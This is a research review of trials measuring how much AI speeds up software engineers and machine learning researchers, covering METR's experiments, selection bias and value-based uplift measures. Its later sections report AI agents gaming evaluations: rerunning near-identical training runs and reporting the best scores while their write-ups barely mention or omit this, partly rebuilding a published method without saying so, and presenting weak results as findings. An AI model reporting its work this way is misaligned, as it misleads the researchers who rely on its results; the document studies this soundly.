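In some other occupations, AI has helped novices most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, a paper on coding agents, cites a study of customer service staff in which AI raised productivity by about 15% on average but by 34% among novices. If programming works the same way, differences in experience could explain why the freelancers gained so much while METR's veteran maintainers lost time.

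The evidence that less experienced programmers gain more from AI is weak. Peng and colleagues found larger gains for people with fewer years of professional coding, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). At Microsoft, Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 39% among developers with below-median time at the company and by 13% among the rest, but the difference could well be chance (p = 0.21). At Google, senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the evidence for that difference is even weaker (p = 0.71). The more experienced developers did not clearly lose time in any of these trials, so seniority alone does not explain why METR found a slowdown.

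"Experience" also means different things in these studies. The freelancers had been coding for an average of six years. The Google engineers had spent at least a year at the company and knew its tools, but had never seen the code they had to change. One participant in *Echoes of AI* had 30 years of experience in software but had not written Java for 15, and thought the task would have taken much longer without AI.

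Knowing the particular code may therefore matter more than years of experience. The set tasks gave people unfamiliar code or had them start almost from scratch, while METR's developers lost the most time on the kinds of task they knew best. The Microsoft result fits this explanation less well, because its developers were presumably working on code they knew and still completed more pull requests, though they may just have made each one smaller.

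Experience with AI may also affect the speed-up, but the evidence is mixed. Regular users of AI tools at Google did not gain significantly more than occasional users. In *Echoes of AI*, habitual users were an estimated 56% faster when they used AI, but they had chosen to become regular users, so practice alone may not explain their speed-up.

### What the trials cannot separate

The freelancers used a 2022 autocomplete tool on a toy server and earned more for finishing quickly. Google's engineers used the company's own 2024 tools on code they had never seen. METR's developers used newer tools on code they knew well, for hourly pay. There are too few trials, with too many differences between them, to work out statistically how much of the disagreement in their results comes from the tool, the task, the person, the measure or the pay. That would require varying these factors within one experiment,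 for example by giving the same programmers both familiar and unfamiliar code and randomly assigning the tool for each task.

Recent reviews have not resolved the disagreement. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that every later study that extended the work to a broader population found a smaller effect than the original 56%. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) examined 48 publications and concluded that the evidence conflicts on both the direction and the size of productivity effects.

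Most of this evidence also predates AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting the next few lines. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that every productivity study it reviews tested autocomplete or chat tools. METR's 2026 follow-up covered newer tools, but its estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive. On the first day of a small industrial comparison, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers with an agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit and were no faster than those without AI on any task. But each task compared two people with an agent to two people without one, so one unusually good programmer can decide the result.

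### One number for a frontier company

Someone who wanted a single speed-up factor for engineers at a frontier company could choose from the following randomized results.

| Trial | Measure | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write a toy web server | 2.26 | 1.3 to 9 |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time to make a set change to unfamiliar code | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
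| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests per week among people who took up Copilot | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| METR, early 2025 | Time on tasks from the developer's own project | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |

One of the two middle rows measures time and the other counts output, so their similar figures are comparable only if Copilot users worked the same hours and kept their pull requests the same size. The average of all four rows, about 1.4, does not describe any group of engineers studied.

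None of the four trials measured machine learning research. The Google trial comes closest in one respect, since Google trains frontier models, but its participants were general software engineers doing one task of about two hours with the tools of summer 2024.

A better estimate would depend on how engineers divide their time. Suppose, for illustration, that AI multiplies an engineer's speed by 2.26 on small, self-contained jobs and by 0.84 on familiar code. An engineer who would spend 80% of their unaided hours on familiar code and the rest on small jobs would need 0.8 ÷ 0.84 + 0.2 ÷ 2.26 = 1.04 times as long with AI, so their overall speed would be 0.96 times what it was without AI. If they would spend 80% of those hours on small jobs instead, it would be 1.69 times. A company-wide estimate therefore requires data on how the company's engineers spend their time, as well as new measurements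 of each kind of work with the AI they use now.

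## How the group working without AI is disappearing

In August 2025, a month after publishing the slowdown result, METR began a second trial to see how the effect of AI was changing as the tools improved. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and the record of changes to it). The design was the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and the new recruits' projects were more varied, including some that were small or recently started.

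Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results the following February.

| Group | Time change | 95% interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

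Both of the new intervals include no effect. The gap between returning and new developers could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what METR's explanations for the first slowdown implied. Those explanations implied that AI would help more on small, young projects, which were more common among the new recruits.

The change from +19% to −18% could have occurred even if AI had not improved. Six of the original developers are missing from the second figure, and the tasks and pay were also different. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* gives a range of results for a repeat of the first trial with no progress in AI, and an 18% saving is well within that range.

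METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these numbers, and does not treat any of them as a measurement of AI's current effect on developers. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the whole method "now unreliable".

### Missing people and missing tasks

During 2025, many open-source developers took up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) then found it harder to recruit and keep participants. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose themselves. One participant in the first trial wanted to help but was torn because they liked using AI so much.

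Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR believes the missing tasks are a minority of all tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so these tenfold speed-ups are missing from the data.

Suppose 100 tasks would each take two hours by hand. With AI, 70 of them take 1.8 hours each and the other 30 take half an hour each. All 100 tasks take 200 hours by hand and 141 hours with AI, so the true speed-up factor is 200 ÷ 141, or 1.42. If the developers withhold the 30 tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining 70 take 140 hours by hand and 126 with AI, and the measured speed-up factor falls to 1.11.

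| Best AI tasks withheld | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 141 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 180 | 136 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 160 | 131 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 140 | 126 | 1.11 |

Random assignment works perfectly in every row, but it cannot correct for tasks that nobody submitted. A bigger trial would only narrow the interval around 1.11.

The remaining 70 tasks also don't show how much AI would have helped with the other 30. If the developers were wrong about the withheld tasks, and each would have taken 2.5 hours with AI, the true factor would be about 1.0 and the reported 1.11 would be too high. METR's view that its estimate is probably a lower bound therefore depends on developers being able to tell which tasks suit AI. The developers' forecasts in the first trial are some evidence that they can.

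Missing participants cause the same problem as missing tasks. METR suspects that it lost the most active adopters of AI. Engineers at frontier companies presumably resemble those adopters more than they resemble the people who were willing to do half their work without AI.

### What the pay cut did

Based on its interviews and surveys, METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' growing confidence in AI. It thinks the lower pay probably contributed too. The two causes can't be separated using the trial, because METR offered everyone the lower rate just as the tools were improving. If METR had offered the old rate, which was $100 an hour higher, to a random half of the people it approached, it could have measured how many refusals the higher pay prevented.

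METR paid $50 an hour, so the developer with the 20-hour task would have earned $1,000 for doing it by hand and $100 for doing it with AI. Being assigned to work without AI meant 18 more hours of work at that rate. Someone who valued an hour of their time at $40 might accept that, while someone who valued it at $100 would keep the task out of the trial. If the pay were $150 an hour, both might submit the task, unless they found the work too tedious to do even at that rate.

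The lower pay rate may also have driven away developers who could earn more elsewhere, whatever they thought of AI. Nobody knows whether they would have gained more or less from AI than average, so this part of the bias could go in either direction.

### Unfinished tasks, parallel agents and uneven quality

Some developers submitted a task, learned that they had to do it without AI and never finished it. One completed none of their no-AI tasks, which leaves nothing to compare their AI work with. These unfinished tasks probably make AI look less useful than it is, because people tend to abandon tasks that are going badly, and finishing them would have raised the average time without AI.

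Agents also make it hard to say how long a task took, because the developer often starts another task while an agent works on the first. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and a developer running two agents at once finishes both in 70 minutes. If the developer logs 70 minutes for each task, the trial records a slowdown, with a speedup factor of 0.86. If they split the time and log 35 minutes for each, the factor is 1.71. The second figure is right, since two hours of work took 70 minutes, but it depends on the developer dividing the time sensibly from memory. If the second task was outside the trial, the time saved on it would not appear in the data.

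METR considered this less serious than the missing tasks and people, but still judged the measured times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. The problem will presumably grow as agents become able to work longer without supervision. Screen recordings helped check the reported times in the first trial, but they would not show how to divide an hour between tasks that were running at the same time.

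Some participants also told METR that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in code quality or in the amount of testing and documentation. Comparing completion times understates the benefit of AI if people use it to write extra tests, and overstates the benefit if they accept worse code to finish sooner. METR did not estimate which was more common. Other participants said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted, so even an accurate measurement of time could miss part of AI's value to them.

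### An outside attempt to fill the gap

METR released the data, and the blogger TFD (2026) used them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to look for signs of what was missing. TFD first fitted a regression much like the one METR had used in the first trial and found that developers took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample.

TFD then looked separately at the tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut the time on those tasks by 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. This fits the idea that developers know roughly where AI helps. However, TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that produced a large difference, so the true difference may be smaller.

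A second model let the effect of AI vary between developers. It estimated an average saving of 7%, and 25% for the developer who appeared to benefit most.

TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample that AI helped most. Averaging the observed effects with the larger effects assumed for the missing ones gave a time saving of about 20%, or a speed-up factor of 1.25.

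The assumption that half the tasks were missing is generous, given that METR believes selection affected only a minority. The other assumption, that the withheld tasks resemble the submitted tasks with the largest effects, may be far too cautious. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a 90% time saving. In the imaginary list of 100 tasks, every submitted task shows a 10% saving, so no analysis of those tasks could reveal a 75% saving on the others. TFD gives no confidence intervals and warns that its method cannot truly correct for selection. It is best read as showing that moderate selection could make a 20% saving look like a 6% one.

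### Keeping AI out, and keeping it the same

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025, when METR's second trial was just starting. The experts discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and biology was the most common subject. Only one of them worked at an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about independent trials than about experiments that companies run on their own staff.

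People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. If AI doubles people's speed and they secretly use it on a fifth of the tasks where it is banned, a task that takes one hour with AI will appear to take 1.8 hours on average without it, so the reported speedup will be 1.8 instead of 2. Experts suggested blocking websites, handing out restricted laptops and monitoring the comparison group. They also suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, so that people could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. Paying participants for good results makes a trial more like real work, but it also gives the comparison group a stronger reason to cheat.

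Restricted laptops suit a laboratory exercise better than a trial like METR's, in which people work on their own projects with their own software. The more realistic a trial is, and the longer it lasts, the more chances people in the group without AI have to use a chatbot or learn techniques from colleagues who are allowed one.

The AI can also change during a trial. One expert described planning a study around publicly available models that could run code, then getting more and more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. The company had updated it, and the researchers could no longer access the old version. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and rated only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in other trials.

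The harm from updating the AI during a trial depends on who gets the update. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the AI group gets two different treatments. If everyone switches at once, the comparison with the no-AI group remains fair, but the result is an average over several versions. METR's second trial was of this kind, because developers could use the latest tools as they came out. Its estimates therefore don't measure the effect of any single model, which would be a problem for a regulator who wanted to assess a particular one.

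Experts proposed that companies keep a fixed version of an AI product available to researchers for as long as a study lasts. That seems feasible, but researchers would depend on the cooperation of the companies whose products they were testing.

The comparison group's ordinary tools are also getting better. Suppose a new AI makes programmers three times as fast as they would have been with the tools of 2022, while search engines and editors with built-in AI already make everyone 1.5 times as fast as they would have been with those tools. A trial that lets the comparison group keep these everyday tools would measure only a twofold speedup. The next trial might measure the same speedup even if both groups had become much faster since the first.

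Changes in people's skills can push the result the other way. An expert thought that a complete novice might get little from AI at first and much more after six months of learning to use it. People who rely on AI may also get out of practice at working by hand and lose patience with it. A participant in METR's trial said that too much work "the old fashioned way" was like crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If such a person is slow without AI, some of the measured speed-up may reflect how much they resent being assigned to work without it. Researchers cannot hide the assignment as they could with a placebo.

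Engineers who lost their AI tools yesterday, engineers who had a year to readjust and engineers who never had the tools would all work at different speeds. A trial conducted today can directly measure only the first group, regardless of which group an attribution rule uses as its baseline.

### Possible repairs

METR suggested several ways to make the comparison usable again. Three of them (work records, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone) don't use a randomized no-AI group, while the others are meant to keep one.

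Shorter, more intensive trials might attract developers who would refuse to give up AI for half of their work over several months but would agree to do so for a few days. A short trial also leaves less time for models to change, and researchers could watch participants closely enough to deal with overlapping tasks. But a 20-hour task barely fits into such a trial, and some developers expect AI to help most on tasks that long. A few days is also too short to show how people reorganize their work around AI or readjust to working without it.

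**Higher pay** is the simplest answer to refusals, and the hourly rate a trial needs should rise as developers come to value AI more. But pay does not always work. Ruben Bloom withheld tasks from the first trial even at $150 an hour. Engineers at frontier companies would probably want much more than open-source volunteers do, and their employers would also have to accept delays to their projects.

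**Fixed tasks.** If researchers choose the tasks, participants cannot withhold the ones that AI does best. This is the most direct solution to the problem in the imaginary list of 100 tasks, but people can still decline to take part, or give up when they learn that they must work without AI. Fixed tasks also make the trial artificial, as in the earlier trials that used them, and researchers could bias the result by choosing tasks that happen to suit AI or happen not to.

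Fixed tasks also become expensive as AI improves. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 by hand, paying 50 people in each group $150 an hour would cost $15,000 for the AI group and $150,000 for the other. Almost all of the money would pay for work that participants could have finished much sooner with AI.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an online proposal, avoids that cost by estimating how long a task would take without AI instead of measuring it. For example, a person might need 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter unaided. Engineers would then do the task with the latest AI, and researchers would compare their time with the estimate. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

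That is cheap enough to repeat for every major model, but the comparison with unaided work would no longer be experimental. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand, the reported speed-up factor is twice what it should be. Errors in individual estimates would partly cancel out over 50 tasks, but a general tendency to overestimate would not. Paying people to do a small random sample of the tasks by hand would at least reveal that tendency.

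Randomizing people instead of tasks would stop participants from withholding tasks, but it would make recruiting harder, because heavy users of AI would face an even chance of losing it completely. Participants assigned to work without AI might also quit, leaving a comparison group of people who didn't mind working without it.

The estimate would also be less precise. Suppose METR had randomized its 57 developers into two groups, and their typical times had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. A fairly slow developer would then take about 1.6 times as long as an average one. Even with many tasks from each person, the confidence interval around an estimate of no effect would run from about 23% less time to 30% more. Adjusting for each developer's past speed would narrow the interval, but METR would still need far more people to detect a modest effect.

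One trial could combine these designs. A well-paid, two-day trial with set tasks and supervised computers could probably still find people willing to work without AI, and its result would be much easier to interpret than −4% or −18%. But that result would apply to set tasks over two days, and METR designed its original trial to avoid that kind of result.

### What METR has done since

METR does not appear to have published a redesigned trial comparing work with and without AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling as METR's work on how far AI has automated software engineering and AI research. The survey (METR, 2026) asked people to estimate how much AI had changed the value of their work.

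METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, runs to the end of November 2026 and includes one new uplift trial. In this pilot, METR gave everyone the same fine-tuning script to speed up. METR had proposed fixing the task and randomizing people in February, and the pilot did both, but it compared two models and nobody had to work without AI.

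## Trials on machine learning research tasks

METR's pilot differs from the earlier trials in both design and subject. It involved making fine-tuning scripts run faster, which machine learning researchers spend time on, while the other trials covered ordinary software work such as web servers and bug fixes.

Writing code is only one part of a research project. A researcher might suspect, for example, that language models would learn more if they saw easier examples first. They have to decide whether the idea is worth a month of work and a share of the company's chips. Then they choose how large a model to test it on, what to compare it with and how often to repeat each run, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can give different scores. They write the code, wait hours or days for the models to train, and look at a result that may be a real improvement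 or noise. If it looks like noise, they decide whether to try a variation or drop the idea.

Trials of ordinary programming measure coding but miss most of the other work in research, because someone has usually decided what to build before timing begins. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of most tests of AI agents. An agent can use trial and error to raise a fixed score, but not to choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognize that it should start over. METR's trials, at least, also leave out time spent waiting, because they count only the hours a person actively works.

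### A script to speed up in eight hours

The METR researchers Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud ran the pilot. A script can usually be made a little faster, so the task of speeding one up has no definite end. METR therefore compared how long people took to reach the same performance. This took eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.4 hours with Claude Fable 5, which is a 1.8-fold speed-up, or 45% less time.

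The factor depends on the performance level at which one compares the groups. These invented figures for the script's speedup would also give a factor of 1.8.

| Active hours | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

People with the newer model reach 2.0 in 4.4 hours instead of eight, a factor of about 1.8. If the target were 1.5, they would need two hours and the others about 2.8, a factor of only 1.4. If it were 2.2, the factor could not be calculated, because nobody with the older model got that far in the time allowed. By the end of the day, the newer model's script is only 10% faster. When improvements get harder to find, a small difference in quality can correspond to many hours of work.

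Active human time also differs from calendar time. An agent that tests ideas overnight uses none of the participant's eight hours. A model that can work longer without supervision could therefore save a lot of labour without producing the faster script any sooner.

METR describes the participants' work as "hybrid" runs, meaning a person and an AI together. The more of the work the person leaves to the agent, the closer the trial comes to a direct comparison of the two models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an online write-up, gives some idea of what a newer model might add. It describes models working alone to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes, such as shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas and built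 on a stronger starting solution. If the same happened in METR's pilot, some of the time saved would have come from better ideas about what to try, as well as faster coding.

"Specification gaming" in that title means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Speed tasks are prone to it, because skipping half the training also makes a script faster. Researchers running such a trial have to check that the final model is still as good.

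The pilot's main advantage is that every participant gets a capable AI, which should avoid most of the refusals that Becker and colleagues ran into. Researchers could also try to hide which model each participant had, although regular users might recognize a model from its style.

The trial measures only the speedup from one model to the next. If two models each cut a 20-hour job to two hours, the speedup factor is 1 between the models and 10 relative to unaided work. The pilot also used only one task, so its confidence interval can reflect differences between participants but not between tasks, and another script might give a very different factor. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that has had less review than its research posts.

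### Multiplying one step by the next

With enough trials like this, researchers could compare every new model with the one before and multiply the steps into a total. If each term below stands for the time a task takes, the arithmetic looks safe:

no AI ÷ newer model = (no AI ÷ older model) × (older model ÷ newer model)

The older model's time cancels out only if it is the same in both brackets, which requires the same task, similar people and the same standard of result.

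It is easy to make the mistake of multiplying speedups that were measured against different targets. Suppose a second trial found that people with the older model took three hours to match what unaided people achieved in eight, a speedup of 2.7. Multiplying this by the pilot's 1.8 gives about 4.8, but the pilot used a higher target, which was what people with the older model achieved in eight hours. If an unaided person needed 40 hours to reach that target, the older model's speedup would be 5 and the combined speedup would be about 9.

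Differences between tasks can cause an even larger error. In an imaginary project, for example, each model makes coding four times as fast as before but does not help with interpreting results.

| | Hours coding | Hours interpreting results | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Older model | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Newer model | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The whole project speeds up by a factor of 2.5 in the first step and 1.6 in the second, for a total of 4. Trials that measured only the coding would find a factor of 4 in each step, for a total of 16. The second fourfold improvement in coding saves only an hour and a half, because little coding time is left by then.

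Existing trials cannot be chained in this way. Multiplying the 0.84 from METR's first trial by the pilot's 1.8 gives 1.5, but this combines maintainers fixing bugs in their own projects with people making a given script run faster. It also leaves out every improvement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

Running the same task with each new model would keep the standard constant, and *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes something similar, with perhaps two or three engineers trying each task. But each round needs new people, whose habits may differ from the previous group's. Someone used to a recent model might have forgotten how to break work into the small pieces an older one needs, which would make the older model look worse than it was when new. Solutions can also leak into the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have memorized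 the answers.

Errors also accumulate. Five steps of 1.5 each multiply to a total of 7.6. If each step has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 1.9 and the errors are independent, the interval for the total runs from about 4.6 to 12.5. A shared bias is worse, because if every trial overstated its step by 10%, the total would be 61% too high.

At least one step in any such chain must include people working without AI. No randomized trial appears to have measured that step for a whole machine learning project.

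### Checking published research with and without ChatGPT

Social science offers the nearest comparison. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team got a published paper with its data and code at nine in the morning and had seven hours to reproduce some of the results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. (A robustness check is an extra analysis that tests whether a finding survives a different reasonable method.)

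Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT as they liked. The other 35, the "AI-led" teams, had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could upload the paper and ask for a summary, but were not supposed to read the paper or look at the data themselves.

| Outcome | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
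| Minor errors found, per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT made no clear difference to how often people reproduced the results or how long they took. It could not have raised the success rate much, since nearly everyone working without it succeeded. The organizers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves with minimal adjustments, such as changing file paths.

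Finding errors was harder, and the AI-assisted teams did worse at it. They found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims) as the teams without AI (p = 0.006). The study compared the groups on eight main outcomes, which raises the chance of a low p-value by luck. If AI affected none of the outcomes and they were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would still be only about 5%. The result may not apply equally to all teams, because teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups.

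A trial that measured only speed would have missed this difference. Brodeur and colleagues could detect it because they had already found errors in some of the papers and kept them secret. An uplift trial in machine learning could also test whether researchers catch known errors, for example by hiding a mistake in an experiment's code that makes a useless method look good. Researchers who got results in half the time but missed the mistake would have gained very little.

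In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although the trial found no significant difference in time. The developers in METR's trial made a similar misjudgment. The focus groups had only 25 people, who already knew the main results.

The numbers are out of date because the events took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ChatGPT changed versions several times during that period. Participants got co-authorship however well they did, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to try hard. Brodeur and colleagues also relied on the AI-led teams' honesty. They consider the 37% a lower bound on what a properly built autonomous system could have done.

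### AI working alone

In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT reproduced more than a third of the results with little human input, yet adding it to a team of people did not raise their success rate. An uplift trial measures only what an AI adds to people's work, which is different from what it can do alone.

The difference matters because most of the recent evidence on machine learning research comes from agents working alone. Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for calls to Anthropic's models and a further budget for chips. The agent could use the web, but the answers weren't on it. A person was available by chat to fix operational problems without directing the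 research, according to *Transect* (2026), a paper about following what agents do in long runs. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original authors but tested them on small, handpicked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. They also broke explicit length rules, so neither paper met the submission requirements.

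Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also noisy, though scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

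The evaluation had no human comparison either. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher's work might also have been rejected if they'd had only six days.

Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, set a narrower problem that a computer could score. Its test, InnovationEval, required an agent to invent a method for post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text. Epoch compared the agent's method with SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

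On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning almost identical training runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made those reruns and reported the better scores, which makes a useless method look good. If the score of a single run typically varies by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The models' transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

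Before Epoch published, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. The episode also shows how quickly a fixed research task can stop being a fair way to compare successive models.

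More recent tests still found that models had weaknesses in work that requires judgment. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models that month on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

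AI could still give researchers substantial uplift despite these results. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of a project on engineering and the rest on choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. An agent that did all the engineering would cut the researcher's time to 40% of the original, a factor of 2.5, even if the agent failed every shadow evaluation. But if the researcher then had to spend a quarter of the original time checking for inflated results like those in InnovationEval, the factor would fall to about 1.5.

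If agents succeeded without human help, the result would be more informative about uplift than if they failed. Researchers could hand over whole projects if agents could reliably produce papers that the original authors would accept, and the uplift would then depend mainly on how long it took to brief the agents and check their work.

A shadow evaluation could become an uplift trial if people also worked on the unpublished questions and a random half of them used AI. With twenty researchers working six weeks each, the trial would take 120 weeks of skilled labour, and experts would then need days to grade each paper.

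## Why time saved is not the same as value produced

Most uplift trials measure how long people take, and few have experts grade what they produce. The value of the time saved depends on how people use it. A researcher who saves three hours a day could spend them designing a better experiment or building a dashboard that the project hardly needs. A trial that timed a fixed list of tasks would measure the same speed-up in either case.

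### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR described three ways to express how much AI raises someone's productivity. Two of them depend on whether one counts old tasks, which a person would do on a typical day if AI were not available, or new tasks, which the same person does now that AI is available, whether or not they use it for every task.

uplift on old tasks = hours the old tasks take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

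uplift on new tasks = hours the new tasks would take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

value uplift = value of a day's new tasks ÷ value of a day's old tasks

Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but does not help with documents. The engineer keeps the same split after AI arrives.

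| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 1 | 0.5 |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 |

The old tasks are four documents and four pull requests. They take eight hours without AI and six with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or +33%. The new tasks are four documents and eight pull requests, which take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, or +50%.

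Value uplift depends on what the work is worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of each to produce any value. When pull requests double from 4 to 8 and documents stay at 4, value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or 41%. Counting only pull requests would give an increase of 100%.

Value uplift falls between the other two measures. If the engineer had kept the old mix after getting AI, they could have done a third more of everything, or 5.33 of each, for a value of 5.33. They chose a different mix worth 5.66, so the gain in value is larger than the speedup on the old tasks. Before AI, only two-thirds of the new mix would have fitted into eight hours, for a value of 3.77. The engineer was already producing a value of 4, so the gain is smaller than the speedup on the new tasks.

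The size of the gain depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. In the table below, the old tasks and the AI stay the same, and only the way documents and pull requests combine changes.

| What makes the work valuable | New tasks per day | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pull request needs its own document | 5.33 documents, 5.33 pull requests | +33% | +33% | +33% |
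| METR's square-root formula | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Either is as good as the other | 16 pull requests | +33% | +100% | +100% |

A trial that timed the old tasks would find +33% in every case, even though the value uplift is three times as large in the last row as in the first.

The gap between the measures also grows as AI improves. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer completes four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, and four of each with it. The uplift is +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks. If an attribution rule applied whenever AI more than doubled productivity, it would cover this engineer when productivity was measured on new tasks (a factor of 3) but not on old tasks (a factor of 1.67).

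### An inequality from the cost of living

The inequality comes from the theory of price indices, which economists use to measure inflation. When beef gets more expensive and chicken does not, households switch to chicken. The cost of last year's shopping basket then rises by more than the true cost of living, because that basket does not reflect the switch, and the cost of this year's basket rises by less. The Russian economist Konüs derived these bounds in 1924, as *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) explains. METR's version uses hours instead of prices. AI reduces the hours some tasks take, and people switch to those tasks.

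Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematical details. They assume that people divide their time to produce the most value, which requires them to know how much AI helps with each task. They also assume that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value.

Diewert calls the second assumption fairly restrictive for households, since it implies that people with twice the income buy twice as much of everything. The assumption is doubtful for research too. Suppose extra work has diminishing returns, and value is the fourth root of the product of documents and pull requests instead of the square root. The engineer would make the same choices, but value would rise by only 19%, which is less than the uplift on old tasks.

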